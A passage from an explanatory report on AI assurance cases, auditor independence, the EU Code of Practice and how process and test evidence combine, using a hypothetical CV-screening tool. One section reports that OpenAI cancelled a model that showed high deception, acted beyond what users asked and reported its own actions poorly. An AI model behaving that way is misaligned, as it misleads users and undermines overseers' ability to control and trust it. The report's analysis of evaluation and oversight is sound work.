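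AI auditing shares the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The CV firm chooses and pays its ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, and signatories of the Code engage their own outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Repeat measurements may be harder to copy in AI auditing. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two evaluators can honestly disagree about how to test a model, and there is often no limit to compare the result with.

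The AI Office could still rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests without changing who pays. It would need the same model version, prompts and tools, and it can request access to all of these. The more likely obstacle is legal. The Act allows the Office to evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk, and a provider could argue that a routine spot check meets neither condition.

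## Combining process and system evidence in one argument

Even an assessor with excellent access ends up with a stack of test reports, logs, policies and certificates, and still has to decide what they show together. An assurance case is a written argument that sets out this reasoning. It has five parts:

- a top claim about the system
- sub-claims that together make the top claim true, or at least very likely
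- evidence for each sub-claim
- assumptions, which the author accepts without evidence
- doubts, which would defeat the case if they turned out to be justified

A doubt can concern a claim, the evidence for it or the step from one to the other. Suppose the CV firm claims that its tool treats disabled applicants fairly because it passed a test. A critic might find disabled applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected, discover that the developers had seen the test beforehand, or object that only 12 of the test's 1,000 applicants mentioned a disability. To make a good case, a firm has to look for such doubts first, and either answer them or admit that they remain.

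A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In the UK, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before the authorities approve them.

### Which evidence carries the argument

In 2007 Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly proposed basing the main argument on evidence about the product and using process evidence to support trust in that evidence. They warned that a poor process can undermine even the strongest-looking product evidence.

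Under a standard such as IEC 61508, a developer argues that a rigorous process as a whole produces safe software. Habli and Kelly instead tie each piece of process evidence to a particular claim. In a case for the CV tool, stating that the developers could not open the test file would give readers a reason to believe one test result, while stating that they have a quality management system would be too general to give much support.

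*CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) describes a large assurance case built around the product. It covers the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beam, which carries as much energy as a moving aircraft carrier in a width of less than a millimetre. CERN's engineers were in a position rather like that of AI developers, because they had only generic published guidance to follow and did not want to rely solely on experience with smaller accelerators.

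The CERN case has more than 500 nodes in about 100 branches and traces how the design controls each risk. Writing it required understanding the design, whereas Joyce and colleagues point out that people can write a process argument with little or no such understanding.

### A short case for the CV tool

Suppose the CV firm makes this top claim: "In 2028, when employers in Ireland use the tool to screen applicants for office jobs, it will reject at most 30% of the suitable ones." The firm supports this claim with four sub-claims.

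| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate in the test was low enough | The tool wrongly rejected 270 of 1,000 suitable applicants, so the true rate for similar applicants is probably between 24% and 30% | Behaviour |
| The test was fair | Records show that the firm chose the applicants at random, that the developers had never seen them, and that recruiters judged them without seeing the tool's scores | Process |
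| The tested version is the one on sale | A log lists every change to the prompt, the filter and the model | Process |
| The rate still holds | Each month the firm checks how the tool treated 100 suitable applicants | Behaviour |

One month's figure is too noisy to rely on, so the firm pools three months and investigates if the pooled rate reaches 33%. If the true rate is still 27%, the firm will investigate needlessly in about 1% of quarters. If the true rate has risen to 35%, the firm has about a 78% chance of detecting the rise in a given quarter, and if it has risen to 40%, about a 99% chance.

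The case also depends on the firm's assumptions that its supplier reports every update to the model, that applicants in 2028 will resemble those in the test, and that experienced recruiters can recognise a suitable applicant. The assumption about recruiters is the weakest. If recruiters mark down people with foreign degrees, neither the test nor the monthly checks will show it. The firm should list this as an open doubt, which it could reduce by asking other recruiters to judge the same CVs with the names and countries of the universities removed.

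None of the four sub-claims shows that 30% is acceptable. The firm would need a separate argument for that, perhaps a comparison with recruiters working without the tool. Readers might miss this omission in the firm's test report, but in the case they can see that no sub-claim covers it.

### Removing one item at a time

Taking away each item of evidence in turn shows what it contributes.

| Evidence removed | Claim that falls | What the firm can still say |
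|---|---|---|
| Test results | The error rate in the test was low enough | It planned a fair test |
| Records of the test's design | The test was fair | The tool wrongly rejected 27% of these particular applicants |
| Version log | The tested version is the one on sale | Some version of the tool had a rate of about 27% |
| Monthly checks | The rate still holds | The rate was probably at most 30% at release |

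In every row the top claim also loses its support, because it needs all four sub-claims. The firm could replace lost test results with a year of monthly checks, which would cover 1,200 suitable applicants, but by then the tool would have screened thousands of real people without a good estimate of its error rate.

If the firm lost its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, all four sub-claims would still hold. The certificate gives readers some reason to think that the firm keeps proper records, which makes the design records and the version log a little more believable. Making the certificate a fifth sub-claim would be a mistake, because the error rate does not depend on whether the firm has one.

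### How much confidence the combination gives

In the earlier invented example, 700 of 1,000 CV tools were sound, and learning that a tool came from a certified firm raised a buyer's confidence from 70% to about 73%. Suppose buyers can also see the result of a test that 95% of sound tools and 20% of unsound ones pass. Then 665 sound tools and 60 unsound ones pass, so a pass alone raises confidence from 70% to about 92%.

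If the test and the certificate are independent, meaning that among sound tools and among unsound tools a pass is equally likely with or without a certificate, a buyer can multiply the likelihood ratios. The odds that a tool is sound start at 7 to 3:

(7/3) × (95/20) × (95/80) ≈ 13.2

Odds of 13.2 to 1 are a probability of about 93%. The certificate has raised the probability by only about one percentage point over the test alone.

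It may add less, because the test and the audit can be wrong for the same reason. Both might depend on the firm's own records of which applicants were suitable. If those records are biased, an unsound tool can pass the test, and the auditor will see only that the records are kept in an orderly way. Unsound tools that pass would then be more likely to come from certified firms than unsound tools that fail. The next table assumes that 95% of the sound tools that pass still come from certified firms.

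| Unsound tools that pass: share from certified firms | Confidence after a pass and a certificate |
|---|---|
| 80% (independent) | 92.9% |
| 90% | 92.1% |
| 95% | 91.7%, the same as after the test alone |
| 98% | 91.5% |

At 98%, the certificate slightly lowers the buyer's confidence, because among tools that have passed the test, unsound ones are now slightly more likely than sound ones to have a certificate. If the buyer knew nothing else, the certificate would raise their confidence.

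In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright study this kind of combination with a probability model of a simplified example. They compare it to running two versions of a program in the hope that one will work when the other fails. This is reasonable only if the versions do not tend to fail on the same inputs, and two lines of argument must likewise not tend to fail together.

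Process evidence can add much more confidence if it addresses a specific way the test can go wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 60 unsound tools passed only because their developers had adjusted them on the test applicants. A buyer can rule those 30 out by checking the firms' access records. If the check excludes none of the sound tools, 665 of the remaining 695 tools are sound, and confidence rises to about 96%. This example illustrates Habli and Kelly's proposal. The records check adds about four percentage points, compared with one for the certificate, because it removes a known source of false passes.

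Adding sub-claims that must all be true has the opposite effect. If a reader is 95% confident in each of the CV tool's four sub-claims, and they are independent, the reader should be only about 81% confident that all four are true (0.95⁴). Reaching 95% overall would require nearly 99% confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which also needs every claim to be true. It concludes that high confidence in the individual claims would be very hard to reach, especially where assessors have to judge future outcomes. Several different arguments for the same claim might help, provided they do not share an error.

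### The Code's reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes close to requiring an assurance case, because the company must justify its decision to proceed in the Model Report and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must also detail its safety margins, describe how it made the decision, and say whether outside evaluators influenced it.

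| Part of an assurance case | Nearest equivalent in the Code |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The systemic risks from the model are acceptable |
| Sub-claims | Each identified risk is acceptable |
| Evidence | Test results and descriptions of the safeguards |
| Assumptions | Assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems |
| Doubts | Conditions under which the justification fails, and limitations of the safeguards |

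The main thing Measure 7.2 lacks is a rule for connecting these parts. A company could write 20 pages of reasons, attach 200 pages of results, and leave the AI Office to work out which result supports which reason. The measure also does not require the company to state how confident it is or to give the best argument against release.

The conditions for failure could be the most useful part, but they do not have to be measurable. The CV firm's supplier, whose model solved 38% of a set of hacking tasks, might write that its justification fails "if anyone gets the model to solve more than 50%". An outsider with the same tasks could check that. If the supplier instead wrote "if attackers become substantially more capable", people would disagree about whether the condition had been met.

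The Code also gives outsiders a chance to find doubts that the signatory missed. After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and its disclosure procedure normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The signatory chooses the criteria for selecting evaluators but must publish them.

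### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

An argument for release is only useful if a bad result can stop the release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

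If OpenAI had written an assurance case for the release, these results would have defeated it, whatever certificates or well-written policies the company had. But the results mattered only because OpenAI had a process in which someone ran the evaluations before the launch, compared the model with its predecessor and had the authority to cancel a planned product. An auditor could have confirmed earlier that this process existed on paper. The cancellation is better evidence because it shows that OpenAI applied its standard even when doing so delayed a product.

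Meeting the standard does not show that it is strict enough. A standard of doing no worse than the previous model is weak if that model was already deceptive. OpenAI also wrote its own standards, both in the framework it prepared for the Code and in its older Preparedness Framework, which it still uses, including where its internal practices go further than the law requires. Outsiders do not know how many earlier models only just passed.

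Cancelling a release also does not determine what the company does with the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Similarly, under the Code, a signatory may sell a model, or continue to develop or use it, only if the signatory has found the systemic risks acceptable.

### Finding the right claims and grading the evidence

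A case can be logically sound but address the wrong claim. Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that developers start by assessing the risks of the whole system in a defined set of conditions. They would list the hazards, estimate the severity and likelihood of each, and decide how much risk is tolerable. They would repeat the assessment for every intended use, so a general-purpose model would need separate assessments for recruitment and medicine.

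Khlaaf distinguishes safety from doing what the designers intended. For a self-driving car, "move into the correct lane before a turn" describes what the car should do. A matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. For the CV tool, "rank applicants as experienced recruiters would" describes the intention. A safety requirement might be that a career gap alone must never move a suitable applicant off the shortlist. The firm could test this by removing the gaps from 500 CVs and comparing the rankings.

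This gives someone writing a case better claims to start from, but not the likelihoods to go with them. Khlaaf leaves estimating those to future research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Kim and colleagues' method includes a more practical tool for the assessor, a matrix for grading evidence from interviews and other sources. Each topic gets one grade for the process and another for the outcome, both on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The system then gets an overall grade. One possible result is that the assessor had inadequate access, so a firm cannot do well by withholding evidence.

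The early testing consisted of two pilots, which included interviews with 11 people, and discussions with six experts. In one pilot, a designer of a document-tagging tool said that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". Its intended users disliked it, and the firm never deployed it. An accuracy test would not have revealed these problems. In the other pilot, a user of a housing-allocation tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

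However, Kim and colleagues did not collect data on model performance in either pilot, so they mainly tested the process half of their method. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, and another thought the method less suitable for general-purpose AI. PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

The matrix puts process and outcome grades side by side with equal weight for every topic but, unlike an assurance case, does not show which process evidence supports which outcome. An assessor could use the matrix to gather evidence on the CV tool and then write an assurance case to connect that evidence.

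### Objections and replies

Someone arguing that a system is safe may notice only the evidence that supports this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. The usual remedy is to make the author search for doubts. Joyce and colleagues did this at CERN with a method called eliminative argumentation, and found gaps in the public documentation but no previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence for or against the method, because the system had already run for nearly 15 years and its engineers had presumably found most of the problems. A firm could test its case harder by paying someone outside the team to attack it.

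Cost is another common complaint. A case with 500 nodes may be worthwhile for a $200 million system that protects a $4.75 billion machine, but the CV firm could not afford one. Writing a case also takes money away from testing. Habli and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that partly answers this complaint: the less familiar the problem and the solution, the more extensive and independent the argument and evidence should be. The CV tool's four sub-claims fit on one page, and the firm needs most of the evidence for the AI Act anyway. A frontier model is unfamiliar enough to justify much more argument and evidence.

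Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, worry that if every company invents its own argument, regulators will see hundreds of one-off cases and never build up expertise in judging any type. They also see no repeatable, objective way to decide whether a case is good enough. They prefer the detailed rules of civil engineering, such as a Canadian standard that requires the concrete in certain thin structures to reach a minimum strength after 28 days, which an inspector can measure.

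Detailed rules are probably better where engineers know what to measure and what value is safe. For most AI systems nobody has agreed on either, so a detailed rule written now might require the wrong thing. In the meantime, a shared template for assurance cases would help. If every maker of CV-screening tools had to support the same four sub-claims, regulators could compare the cases and learn which evidence to distrust. The template would also need a claim about usefulness, because a tool that shortlists every applicant never wrongly rejects anyone but is useless to an employer.

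The most serious objection to assurance cases is that there is little evidence they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The main review of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues reply that researchers have not established the value of most other safety activities either, so the useful question is whether a safety case works better than the alternatives.

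One proposed study would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured safety case, a hazard log, and the records that an airborne-software standard requires. Researchers would count safety events over five years of operation. They might plausibly find that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for familiar wheel brakes but reduces safety events for a new system that lets an aircraft taxi by itself. Such a study would be expensive, and companies might not pay for it. CV-screening tools would be much cheaper to study, because wrongful rejections are common enough to count within months.
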